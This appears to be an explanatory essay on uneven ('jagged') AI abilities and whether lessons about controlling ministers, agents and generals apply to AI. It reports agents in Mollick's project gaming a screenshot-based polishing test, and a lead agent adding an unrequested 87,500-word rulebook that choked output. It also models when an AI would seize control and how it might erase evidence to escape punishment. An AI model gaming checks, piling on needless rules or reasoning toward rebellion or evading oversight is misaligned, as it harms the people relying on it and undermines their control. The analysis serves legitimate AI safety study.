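# Uneven AI Abilities and the Limits of Comparing AI with Powerful People

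## Uneven AI abilities and the comparison with powerful people

Today's AI systems outdo skilled people at some tasks and fall short of them at others, and their pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. It complicates the common comparison of powerful AI with powerful people. Societies have centuries of practice in controlling ministers, generals, executives and hired experts who know or can do more than those they serve, and many predictions about AI draw on that practice. How much of it applies when the power is held by an AI with such an unfamiliar mix of abilities?

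Two events in November 2026 illustrate how uneven AI abilities are. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the announcement, in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards an analogy with a simpler problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Hardly anyone had expected it. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

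Eleven days before the proof, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) described a more modest task. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who tests new AI models, had asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He wanted something fun and engaging that would teach poetry without punishing the student. The AI produced a fifteen-week course website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. When Mollick complained, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. The AI fixed each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of the faults itself.

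The proof and the website may have come from different versions of Claude, so they don't necessarily show the abilities of a single system. They do show one ability in which AI clearly exceeds skilled people (a strong point) and one in which it clearly trails them (a weak point). Williams wonders whether this combination might last, leaving a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Williams's article also raises the possibility that the proof is a sign that superintelligence is near.

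### Principals, agents and rent

Economists describe the trouble with delegating work in terms of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. In a house sale, the owner is the principal and the estate agent is the agent. If a first buyer offers £400,000, and another month of phone calls and viewings would bring an offer of £410,000, then on a commission of 1.5% the extra £10,000 is worth £9,850 to the owner and £150 to the estate agent. The extra month would take £500 worth of the estate agent's time, so the estate agent advises the owner to take the first offer.

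The owner will have difficulty catching this. The principal, here the owner, cannot see whether the estate agent really rang every likely buyer. Such unseen conduct is called hidden action. The agent also knows what houses on this street sell for and the principal does not, which is called hidden information. The agency problem is the loss that arises when an agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see all that the agent knows or does, and here that loss is most of £10,000.

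The usual remedy is to pay for results. The owner might offer the estate agent 10% of anything above £400,000. The estate agent then does the extra work, because it costs them £500 and they stand to earn £1,000. The remaining £500 is an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond the least it would have accepted because the principal cannot fully watch or replace it. If the owner could listen to every phone call and knew what the month was worth to the estate agent, they could have paid £500 for the same work. A rival willing to do it for £600 would cut the rent to about £100. Rents shrink as agents become easier to watch and replace, which is why so much of the advice on managing agents is about those two things.

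Anyone who gives a task to an AI is in roughly the same position as the owner. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the written version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages and that mathematicians can barely read it. All this hidden information did little to reduce confidence in the result, because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain Lean's tools and mathematics library, followed a day later. It reported that dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had passed it, and two further tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis and not a weaker statement. The mathematicians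 could therefore trust the conclusion without following the argument. Nobody has a checker of that kind for a poetry course, so Mollick had to look at the website and decide whether it was any good.

The Auden website also differs from the house sale in why the work fell short. The estate agent knows what the owner wants and has a reason to deliver less. Nothing in Mollick's account suggests that the AI stood to gain from a dull website; it seems to have misjudged what its user wanted. Textbook agency theory is mostly about motive. Competence matters in it mainly because candidates may conceal their true ability before they are hired, and a principal who hires a brilliant candidate does not usually expect to have to explain an ordinary word like "fun".

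### What a human power analogy is

A human power analogy is a prediction about how AI will behave, or what will restrain it, based on how powerful people behave or what restrains them.

Some of these analogies draw on lessons about restraining agents. Owners tie pay to results, firms have one employee approve a payment and another make it, and voters can dismiss governments. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. Someone who reasons from such cases expects similar arrangements to restrain an AI, or expects an AI to evade them in the same ways people have.

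Other analogies draw on lessons about how people's conduct changes as they gain power. If the saying that power corrupts applies to AI, a well-behaved assistant may behave worse once it has more to gain and less to fear. Employers rely on a more hopeful lesson when they trust someone with a large budget because that person handled a small one honestly. By the same reasoning, an AI's good behaviour in minor tasks would be evidence of how it will behave in major ones.

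Lessons of both sorts rest on facts about people that nobody states because they have never varied much. A cunning minister also sleeps, needs clerks, can guess what would outrage the public, and understands everyday life about as well as the journalists and judges who are watching. These traits occur together in people, but they may not in AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related point in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, which says that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. When an AI has some of these traits without the others, a lesson that depended on the combination can fail in either direction. The AI might escape a restraint that would hold any person, or it might be held back by a weakness that no powerful person has ever had.

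People disagree about how much AI's uneven abilities weaken the comparison with powerful people. Some think the lessons from that comparison still hold because they depend only on delegation and hidden information. Others think a few superhuman abilities are enough to invalidate the lessons, whatever the AI is bad at. Still others assess each lesson separately, based on which abilities it relies on.

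### Where the idea of jaggedness comes from

The observation is much older than the word. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, which people now call Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the paradox as high-level reasoning taking relatively little computation and low-level perception taking a great deal. Language models have also been uneven. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

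The term "jagged frontier" dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, including Mollick, used it after an experiment with consultants who used AI at work. AI does tasks inside the frontier well and tasks outside it badly, and two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides. Mollick later explained, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, that he and his colleagues wanted a name for a pattern of ability that did not match human intuition about difficulty. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In April 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Mollick applied the label "Jagged AGI" to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. Mollick wrote that the models were superhuman in enough areas to change how people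 work, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to find out where they could be trusted.

Writers do not always mean the same thing by uneven AI abilities. The frontier described in 2023 separates tasks an AI does well from tasks it does poorly, so an AI may be excellent at diagnosis and poor at visual puzzles. Mitchell's description also includes erratic results on nearly identical problems. In her example, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems (a few of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average), and the models did substantially worse. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and their particular mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models. The distinction still matters for supervision. A supervisor who learns that an AI is weak at visual puzzles can stop giving it any, but it is harder to plan around an AI that solves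 a problem and then fails when someone adds an irrelevant detail.

Either way, jaggedness is measured against people. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind call it "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People are uneven too. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, and hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. An AI with the same pattern of abilities would count as smooth on their definition, while a pocket calculator is extremely jagged. They use a population as the baseline because any one person has unusual strengths and weaknesses. This definition suits the question about power fairly well, because the disputed lessons came from watching people and might not hold for an AI whose abilities depart from the human pattern.

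### Measuring the unevenness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure the departures. It starts with a list of tasks, and choosing that list requires judgment. Psychologists' categories of cognitive ability, such as memory and reasoning, provide a principled list of ten to twenty entries, but it may leave out skills that no human has, and a good score on a cognitive test may not carry over to real work. Practical skills such as coding and writing are easier to interpret, but there are far too many of them, with about 14,000 in one European catalogue. A list based on what people currently use AI for would interest policymakers, but it would always be out of date.

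For each task on the list, the next step is to find out how far the AI stands from people, counted in units of the spread among people. Let x be the AI's score on a task, μ the average human score, and σ the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely people differ. The z-score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of +1 means that the AI stands one standard deviation above the human average. Some tasks would produce absurdly large values, because AI is so far ahead on them or because people cannot do them at all. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the score at a limit C, for which they suggest 3:

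z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

Scores are clipped to the range from −3 to +3. The paper describes the ceiling as somewhat arbitrary and suggests tying it to a human landmark such as the 99.9th percentile, which is about 3.1 if scores follow a normal distribution. The AI's jaggedness profile is the set of its clipped scores across all the tasks.

The jaggedness index J then boils the profile down to one number, the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

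J = √( (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

Here N is the number of tasks, z′ᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. J ranges from 0 to C and measures how much the scores vary across tasks, not how high they are. An AI two standard deviations better than people at every task would have a J of 0, as would one two standard deviations worse at every task.

Morris and colleagues do the calculations for two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-problem mathematics competition for strong school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

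| Model | Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Model's score | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | +0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, which would put the model in roughly the top 3% of the people in the comparison. Its visual reasoning would put it in about the bottom 16%. The two scores average 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so J = 1.50. (With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between the scores.) Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the puzzles. Its average is higher, at 1.38, and its J is lower, at 0.91, so it is both more capable and smoother.

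Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method, and Morris and colleagues use them only for that. The figures still need some care, because the mathematics scores compare the models with a group that Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle scores compare them with people in general. If the mathematics scores instead compared the models with ordinary adults, few of whom could solve a single AIME problem, both models would almost certainly get the maximum score of 3. J would then be about 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one. J would still be lower for the newer model, but the size of the unevenness depends heavily on the people chosen for comparison.

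The index also ignores any improvement on a task once an AI has reached the ceiling of +3. A program that would win a school competition and one that could prove the Riemann hypothesis might both score +3 for mathematics. If an AI's weak abilities improve while its strong ones move further beyond human level, J falls and the AI's abilities look more even. A falling J is therefore poor evidence that an AI is becoming more like a powerful person.

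J also doesn't depend on which abilities are high and which are low. If the mathematics and visual reasoning scores in the table were swapped, J would stay at 1.50. But Morris and colleagues describe two kinds of jagged AI with opposite implications for safety. One has superhuman skill at coding or science but little common sense, and might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the damage. The other lacks the breadth to carry out a complicated plan alone and needs people to make up for its weak abilities. An agent's dependence is its need for something that only its principal or other people can supply, and Morris and colleagues think that a highly dependent AI arguably poses less risk of escaping control than a smooth one. They leave the relation between their measures and real risks to future experiments. An observer would have to look at the whole ability profile, not just J, to tell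 the reckless AI from the dependent one.

### The profile in late 2026

No one has published a full profile of this kind for the newest models. The closest is Mollick's account of Fable 5.2. Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts on most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and dealings with other people, and judges that the model "almost" meets this standard. From a single prompt, it turned a small USB keyboard into a games console with six games that worked first time, though Mollick could find no public instructions for doing so. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and have moved towards taste and judgment. These are one tester's impressions; Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2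 and Jagged AGI*, found them convincing but could not afford to repeat the tests. The oddest comes from a project in which teams of AI agents built 3D worlds, 328 of them in the first two days. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), recounts what happened when Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They treated polishing as a contest in which a new version had to beat the old one on twelve screenshots, and some teams began touching up only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote rules against it, then kept adding rules without deleting any. Within twelve days it had produced an unrequested handbook of 87,500 words, and the number of new worlds had dropped from hundreds a day to about ten. The project's many AI reviewers found plenty of faults, but none of them checked whether the whole procedure had grown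 too heavy. Mollick conceded that the trouble began with a vague instruction, and often could not tell whether the agents or the way they had been managed was at fault.

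## The case that lessons about human agents still apply

Office managers also face Mollick's difficulty in telling bad workers from bad management. Some people conclude that AI, however odd its abilities, poses a problem that economists and political scientists already understand fairly well. The economist Robin Hanson argues this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems get better at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, while people lose the ability to steer towards what they actually want. Hanson saw this as a case of agents serving their principals badly, and he found nothing in the large literature on such agents to suggest that it would end in disaster.

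Hanson accepts that AI agents will cause losses, but expects the losses to grow roughly in line with the work. Suppose that agents waste or keep 10% of the value of a job worth £100, so the principal gets £90. If abler agents raise the value to £1,000 and the lost share stays at 10%, the principal gets £900. The lost share would have to exceed 91% before the principal was worse off than at the start. Christiano's catastrophe requires a rise of that kind, or agents who do more damage than their work is worth. (Hanson sets aside a separate worry, that AIs might out-earn people and end up owning most capital. That could happen even if every AI served its employer faithfully.)

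Much of Hanson's confidence comes from the way economists build their models. They typically assume an agent who reasons perfectly in every situation, and they still tend to find modest rents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give a small example. A gold miner can work hard or slack off, and the employer cannot see which. A good result is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good result from one third to two thirds. With nothing to gain from effort the miner slacks, and the employer can expect $1,000. If the employer pays $100 for each good result, the miner works hard and the expected profit is

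(2/3 × $1,900) + (1/3 × $500) ≈ $1,433

An employer who could watch the miner all day would make at most $1,500, so being unable to see the miner's effort costs the employer at most $67, or less than 5%. The miner already chooses the best response to any offer, so a cleverer miner would do no better. Rauba and colleagues want to use the same tools on teams of AI agents, in which a supervising AI cannot see everything its subordinates have read or how they reached their answers.

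Hanson does list conditions that make agents harder to manage:

- Principals and rival agents see less of what the agent knows and does.
- Information about results is less reliable.
- Luck plays a larger part in turning effort into results.
- Agents and principals are more impatient and more averse to risk.
- The agent is harder to replace because few others are like it.
- The principal can threaten more extreme outcomes.
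- Agents can coordinate with one another more easily.

Intelligence is not on the list, but some of the listed conditions may well apply to AI. A customer can replace one copy of a model with another in seconds, but the new copy will have the same faults. Identical copies might also coordinate more easily than rival estate agents do.

Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a more capable minister, or would suffer if all the candidates became more capable. In that second case, a treasurer who got better at hiding money would face rivals who had got better at finding it. Hanson suspects the child would be better off with the most capable ministers, and thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to show why. Critics reply that the child's safety depends on much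 besides how capable the ministers are.

### Specialists who need people

The ministers in this story have no particular weak points. If AI does, people who trust the lessons about human agents can also argue that an agent who cannot do everything has to ask for help.

Morris and colleagues suggest two ways that very jagged abilities could make an AI safer. First, an AI that was superb at one skill and poor at others might get stuck on tasks that need several together, such as planning a biological attack, which takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. Second, people would have to step in to fill the gaps, and would probably watch the AI more closely while they did. In Hanson's terms, the agent would have less room for hidden action. Any such protection would last only as long as the gaps, and Morris and colleagues suggest that improvement in an AI's weakest abilities may be a sign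 that it is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

Helen Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects something similar in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She thinks AI may stay uneven for a long time, partly because some work is so hard to check. "Centaurs", in which a person works with an AI and makes up for its weaknesses, may therefore last as well. Toner sees this as good news for AI control, which is research on monitoring and confining AI systems whose goals may differ from their users'. These are the most tentative ideas in the talk, and she stresses that a world of uneven AI could still be risky and disruptive.

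Toner also expects many people to keep their positions of power while relying more and more on advice from AI, roughly like Hanson's young monarch. The argument from dependence looks weakest in this case. Mollick had to inspect the Auden course to correct it, so the AI's need for help led to scrutiny. An AI that needs a minister's signature gets no such scrutiny if the minister signs whatever it drafts.

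### Agents who know more

Human experts have lopsided advantages too. An estate agent may know far more than a client about house prices but no more about anything else. Economists have measured what this costs clients by studying how experts act when they are their own clients.

In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared houses that American estate agents owned with houses they sold for other people. After allowing for the houses' recorded features, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a £400,000 house, 3.7% is £14,800, of which an agent on a 1.5% commission would receive only £222. The true loss to clients is smaller if agents' own houses are also better in ways the records miss. Even if they aren't, the typical client still got about 96% of what the agent would have got. Clients can look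 up what their neighbours' houses sold for and can turn down offers. Both probably help to keep the loss small, although the comparison doesn't measure their effect.

Childbirth is a harder test, because a patient in labour can hardly get a second opinion. American obstetricians who charge by the procedure typically earn a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compares mothers who were doctors with other highly educated mothers, using birth records from California and Texas, which account for almost a quarter of American births. The doctors were 7–9% less likely to have a caesarean. Applied to California's overall rate of about 33%, that would mean two or three fewer operations per hundred births. The gap came from caesareans that followed an attempt at labour, where the guidelines are often vague. Differences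 in hospital and obstetrician explained only a fifth to a quarter of the gap.

The two economists then compared hospitals with different financial incentives. About 15% of Californian births take place in hospitals owned by a health insurer, where nearly all the doctors are salaried and an unnecessary operation costs the hospital money. Mothers without medical training had fewer caesareans in these hospitals than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had the same risk-adjusted rate in both kinds of hospital, which suggests that their knowledge protected them from the effect of the fees.

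Johnson and Rehavi's model shows why the overuse has limits. Let π be the extra profit from a caesarean, p the chance that the patient can judge the advice for herself, and d the distance by which she falls short of needing the operation. An informed patient refuses an unnecessary operation and resents the advice. Let g(d) be the value to the obstetrician of her satisfaction with correct advice; bad advice costs the obstetrician the same amount. Recommending an unnecessary caesarean is then worth (1 − p)π − p·g(d) on average, and honest advice is worth p·g(d). The obstetrician gives the bad advice only if

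(1 − p)π > 2p·g(d)

With an extra profit of $400 and a 10% chance that the patient is informed, the obstetrician will recommend the operation whenever g(d) is below $1,800. If the chance is 50%, the limit falls to $200. So only borderline patients receive unnecessary operations, and fewer of them do when patients are more likely to be informed.

Doctors may differ from other mothers in, for example, their attitude to risk or their worries about malpractice. Johnson and Rehavi argue that such differences could explain one of the results but not the whole pattern, which includes better health for the doctors and their babies. They cite an estimate that Americans may spend as much as $210 billion on unnecessary treatment, a huge sum even though it is a modest share of health spending, at nearly 10%. That fits Hanson's view that losses grow with the size of the activity.

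### Agents who hold the weapons

An estate agent may cost a client 4% of the price of a house but cannot take the house. Soldiers are a better test of whether the lessons hold for agents with dangerous abilities, because an army can take over a country.

In *Armed Servants*, the political scientist Peter Feaver treats elected civilians as principals and the armed forces as their agents. Officers may do as they are told or "shirk" by following their own preferences. They obey when the penalty for shirking, multiplied by the probability that civilians will catch and punish them, is at least as large as what they would gain from it. Samuel Huntington had earlier argued that professional officers would serve any legitimate government if civilians left military matters to them. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver and Eliot Cohen have shown that American practice has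 not followed Huntington's pattern in war or in peace.

Even in the United States, insubordinate generals are not always punished. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) examines two clear cases of insubordination. General Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. General Colin Powell blocked President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but kept his post. Both presidents had trouble getting their way, but neither faced a coup.

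Feaver's calculation assumes that the principal can still punish the agent, but a successful coup removes that ability. An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The losses from coups are hard to call modest. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader. In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader.

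McMahon and Slantchev nevertheless think that the dilemma leaves something out, because a general who seizes power also inherits the government's enemies. In their model, a general has strength S, which is competence multiplied by resources. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1) and costs the general c. The general must also face an outside enemy of strength T, and wins with probability S/(S + T). Ruling in person is worth 1, life under the present ruler is worth b, and defeat is worth nothing. The general therefore compares two values:

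loyalty = b × S/(S + T)

coup = S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

With b = 0.25, c = 0.3 and S = 4, a general facing a weak enemy (T = 1) gets 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so the general rebels. Against a stronger enemy (T = 4), loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so the general stays loyal. The coup is worth less in the second case because a general who seizes power is then more likely to lose the war.

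Ability makes the general more dangerous. If greater competence raises S from 4 to 9 while T stays at 4, a coup is worth 0.32 and loyalty only 0.17. But the ruler controls the budget and can cut the abler general's resources until S is back at 4. The country is then as well defended as before, for less than half the money. In the model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is always appoints the most competent general and never suffers a coup, though the army is sometimes weaker than the country needs. This supports Hanson's intuition about the young monarch, if the monarch controls the budget and can tell how able the ministers are.

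Coups occur in the model when the general knows how strong the enemy is and the ruler doesn't. A ruler who fears a strong enemy gives the general a large army, and a general who knows the enemy is weak can use that army for a coup. The danger comes from hidden information, the first item on Hanson's list.

Real rulers have had mixed results. Saddam Hussein loosened the restrictions on the Iraqi army during the war with Iran, when the state's survival was at stake. McMahon and Slantchev tried to trace 27 senior commanders from the last two years of the war and found that 19 kept their posts or were promoted afterwards. Muammar Gaddafi, who had himself taken power in a coup, deliberately kept the Libyan army weak and ruled for 42 years. In Uganda, Milton Obote grew afraid of General Idi Amin and demoted him, but Amin overthrew him in 1971. Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950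 and 1970 despite its conflict with Israel, and Malian soldiers deposed their president during a rebellion in 2012. McMahon and Slantchev mention Syria and Mali to show that a country's enemies remain after a coup, but these cases also show that having an enemy doesn't guarantee a loyal army.

### Institutions and the limits of agents

Institutions account for much of the restraint in these cases. The insurer's hospitals changed how they paid their doctors, Truman had the legal power to dismiss a general, and Gaddafi decided what the army could have. Each arrangement also relied on traits of the agents themselves, which an AI may not share.

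| Restraint | Example | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and privilege | Salaried obstetricians, favoured officers | Wants something the principal can give |
| Competition | Estate agents | Has rivals with similar skills who don't collude |
| Dismissal | MacArthur | Cannot or will not resist it |
| Trouble coordinating | Large armies | Needs others who might refuse or inform |
| Other needs | A general with a war to fight | Cannot keep power by winning a coup alone |
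| Legitimacy | American officers | Accepts the principal's right to decide |

Plotters' difficulty in coordinating depends most clearly on human limits. They must prepare in secret, trust one another not to back out, and persuade other units to join in or stand aside. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that this may get harder as an army grows larger and more complex, which might help explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean armies stayed out of politics. Rulers can also make coordination harder by splitting up their forces. This works only because soldiers are separate people with their own fears, and copies of an AI may not have the same trouble coordinating.

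It is hard to say whether lessons about legitimacy apply to AI. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, write that senior American officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works, so they don't seem to obey because they have calculated the odds of punishment. *Principled Agents* (2017), which builds on Feaver's framework, adds this element to agency theory as "service culture". Feaver has also come to stress norms. Reviewing thirty years of American experience in *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) singles out the norm that civilians have "the right to be wrong". Under this norm, the party who knows more gives way to the party who knows less, which is what most people want from AI. Armies teach it to recruits who arrive with ordinary human loyalties, and it is an open question whether AI developers can teach it as reliably.

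Someone who thinks the old lessons still apply can concede that AI lacks several of these human limits and answer that its weak points take their place. A general needs soldiers, and an uneven AI may need people to do physical work or keep a long project on course. McMahon and Slantchev's model can be adapted to show how much this might matter. Let a be an agent's chance of seizing control and h its chance of coping with whatever comes next. Their general uses the same strength for both, but a jagged agent could be excellent at the first and poor at the second. If h is the same whether or not the agent rebels, rebellion pays only when

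h × (a − b) > c

With b and c as before and a 95% chance of seizing control, h must exceed 43%. If people's help would make a loyal agent certain to cope, a rebel would need a 58% chance of coping without it. By this reasoning, an AI could be almost sure of winning a struggle for control and still have no reason to start one. This assumes that the agent knows its own weaknesses. The AI that built Mollick's poetry course noticed none of the course's faults, and an agent with a similar blind spot about its own abilities might rebel, fail and do a great deal of damage.

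## The case that a few superhuman abilities break those lessons

Every ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model knows that a general might attempt a coup, and the gold miner's employer knows that the miner can work hard or slack off. Someone who knows an agent's options can arrange pay and punishment around them. An AI that is far better than people at even one thing may have options that nobody has listed. Some people think this is enough to make the old lessons fail, no matter what the AI is bad at.

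Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, checked Hanson's argument against the economics it relied on. Hanson had pointed out that economists' models contain perfectly rational agents and still tend to produce modest rents. Carlier and Davidson found that the principals in these models are nearly always perfectly rational too. After a long search, and conversations with several contract theorists, they knew of only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists have had little reason to write more. When they study a gap in reasoning, they usually have in mind a firm that profits from its customers' mistakes, and in those models the firm is the principal. (One reader complained that the essay doesn't describe the search, so there may be others.)

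In a model where the principal is perfectly rational and knows every option, the principal cannot expect to lose by delegating, because they would reject any arrangement that left them worse off than having no agent. Such a model can show how the principal and agent divide the gains, but not whether delegation might end in disaster, because its assumptions rule that out.

The results also depend heavily on details. The gold miner's employer lost less than 5% by being unable to watch the miner, but that example put the miner's cost of working hard at about $33 at most. If that cost were $240, the employer would have to offer $720 for each good result, since hard work raises the chance of one by only a third. The expected profit would be $1,020. An employer who could watch the miner would pay just the $240 and make $1,260, so the loss is now 19%. Hanson objected that people make this complaint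 about every economic theory, and could make it about theory in any field. That is a fair defence of the models, but it is still risky to apply a typical loss from them to an agent unlike any they describe.

Even an accurate estimate of rents might miss the main harm. When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether the gradual catastrophe that Hanson had criticised required enormous agency rents, he said it didn't. AI systems might earn ordinary rents and grow collectively rich, and the harm would come later if they used their wealth in a conflict with people. Similarly, if an employee saved their wages, bought a gun and shot their employer, that terrible harm would not be counted as rent.

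### Actions nobody thought of

In most of the models, the principal knows every action open to the agent. This assumption matters most when an AI has a few superhuman abilities. Suppose a shop wants a report on its rivals' prices. A good report is worth £900, and the shop offers the agent a third of that. The owner expects the agent to read public price lists, which takes £100 worth of effort. But an agent that is brilliant at hacking could copy the rivals' records for £10 worth of effort. The report would be just as good, and the resulting lawsuits would cost the shop £20,000.

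| Agent's action | Does the owner know of it? | Agent's gain | Shop's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Yes | £0 | £0 |
| Read public price lists | Yes | £300 − £100 = £200 | £600 |
| Break into rivals' computers | No | £300 − £10 = £290 | £600 − £20,000 = −£19,400 |

With only the first two rows, delegating is worth £600 to the shop. With the third row added, it loses the shop £19,400, although the task and the contract are the same. An ordinary analyst could in theory break in too, but if learning how took £5,000 worth of effort, the analyst would lose £4,700 by doing it, and the owner would never have to think about it. One ability that makes one action easy is enough to reverse the result. The agent gains only £90 more than it would from honest work, which is tiny compared with the damage.

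An owner who thought of the break-in could deter it with a fine. If the owner had a 10% chance of catching the agent, any fine above £900 would make honest work the agent's better choice. The owner in the table sets no fine because they never think of the break-in.

The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that anyone can write down a model in which a principal rewards an outcome without realising that a harmful action would achieve it. Economists may have thought such a model not worth studying because its conclusion follows so directly from its assumption. Garrett warned against reading the literature as proof that such things cannot happen. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a more drastic case, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that does so very quickly but also uses up a quarter of the oxygen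 in the atmosphere. The machine's chemistry is superhuman, though somebody would still have to manufacture and spread the catalyst.

### Contracts nobody can enforce

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious abuse. The modest losses they find therefore depend on a restraint that a powerful AI might escape. Hanson had imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing capable ministers, and Armstrong answered with real monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, who became Richard III and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him.

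Armstrong's list of deposed children can't show how dangerous capable ministers are, because it gives no rates. As one reader replied, it would be more useful to compare how often ministers depose children with how often they depose adults. If the rates are similar, the gap in ability between ruler and minister may not matter much. The examples do show that a principal can lose everything when no outside power protects them.

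Carlier and Davidson agree with the objection that most models assume enforceable contracts, and that this would be wrong if AI quickly became too powerful for courts and police to punish. But they think the assumption is reasonable while AIs are about as clever as people, or if people can use powerful AIs to enforce the rules. They add that people who found they couldn't enforce agreements with AI would promptly stop using it. One commenter doubted this, saying that people might find out too late, or might carry on because the everyday losses were small compared with the benefits. Another thought the objection didn't apply, because people direct an AI mainly by shaping its motivations and seldom by offering it a legal contract.

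The phrase "about as clever as people" is also hard to apply to an AI with uneven abilities. To punish an agent, someone has to notice the offence and trace it back to whoever did it. An agent that can break into a rival's computers may also be able to erase the evidence. If this cut the chance of catching it from 10% to 0.1%, the smallest fine that would deter it would rise from £900 to £90,000, even if the agent were not clever at anything else.

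*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to public institutions. Independent central banks are acceptable partly because legislators can change the banks' mandates and occasionally do. The same arrangement would fail for a superintelligent AI that legislators could not in practice overrule. People might be able to overrule a more uneven AI on most matters, but not on the one where it excels.

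### The search for better models

In comments on the original argument, Hanson wrote that anyone who believes a gap in intelligence creates large problems should offer a concrete model of it. Hanson added that economists already have some models of limited principals with perfectly rational agents, and that these don't show huge additional rents. When Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked which models these were, Hanson replied with a link to a search for academic papers, and later with three papers. Wei Dai reported that none of the three fitted the description, because each had a limited agent and a principal who was either perfectly rational or equally limited.

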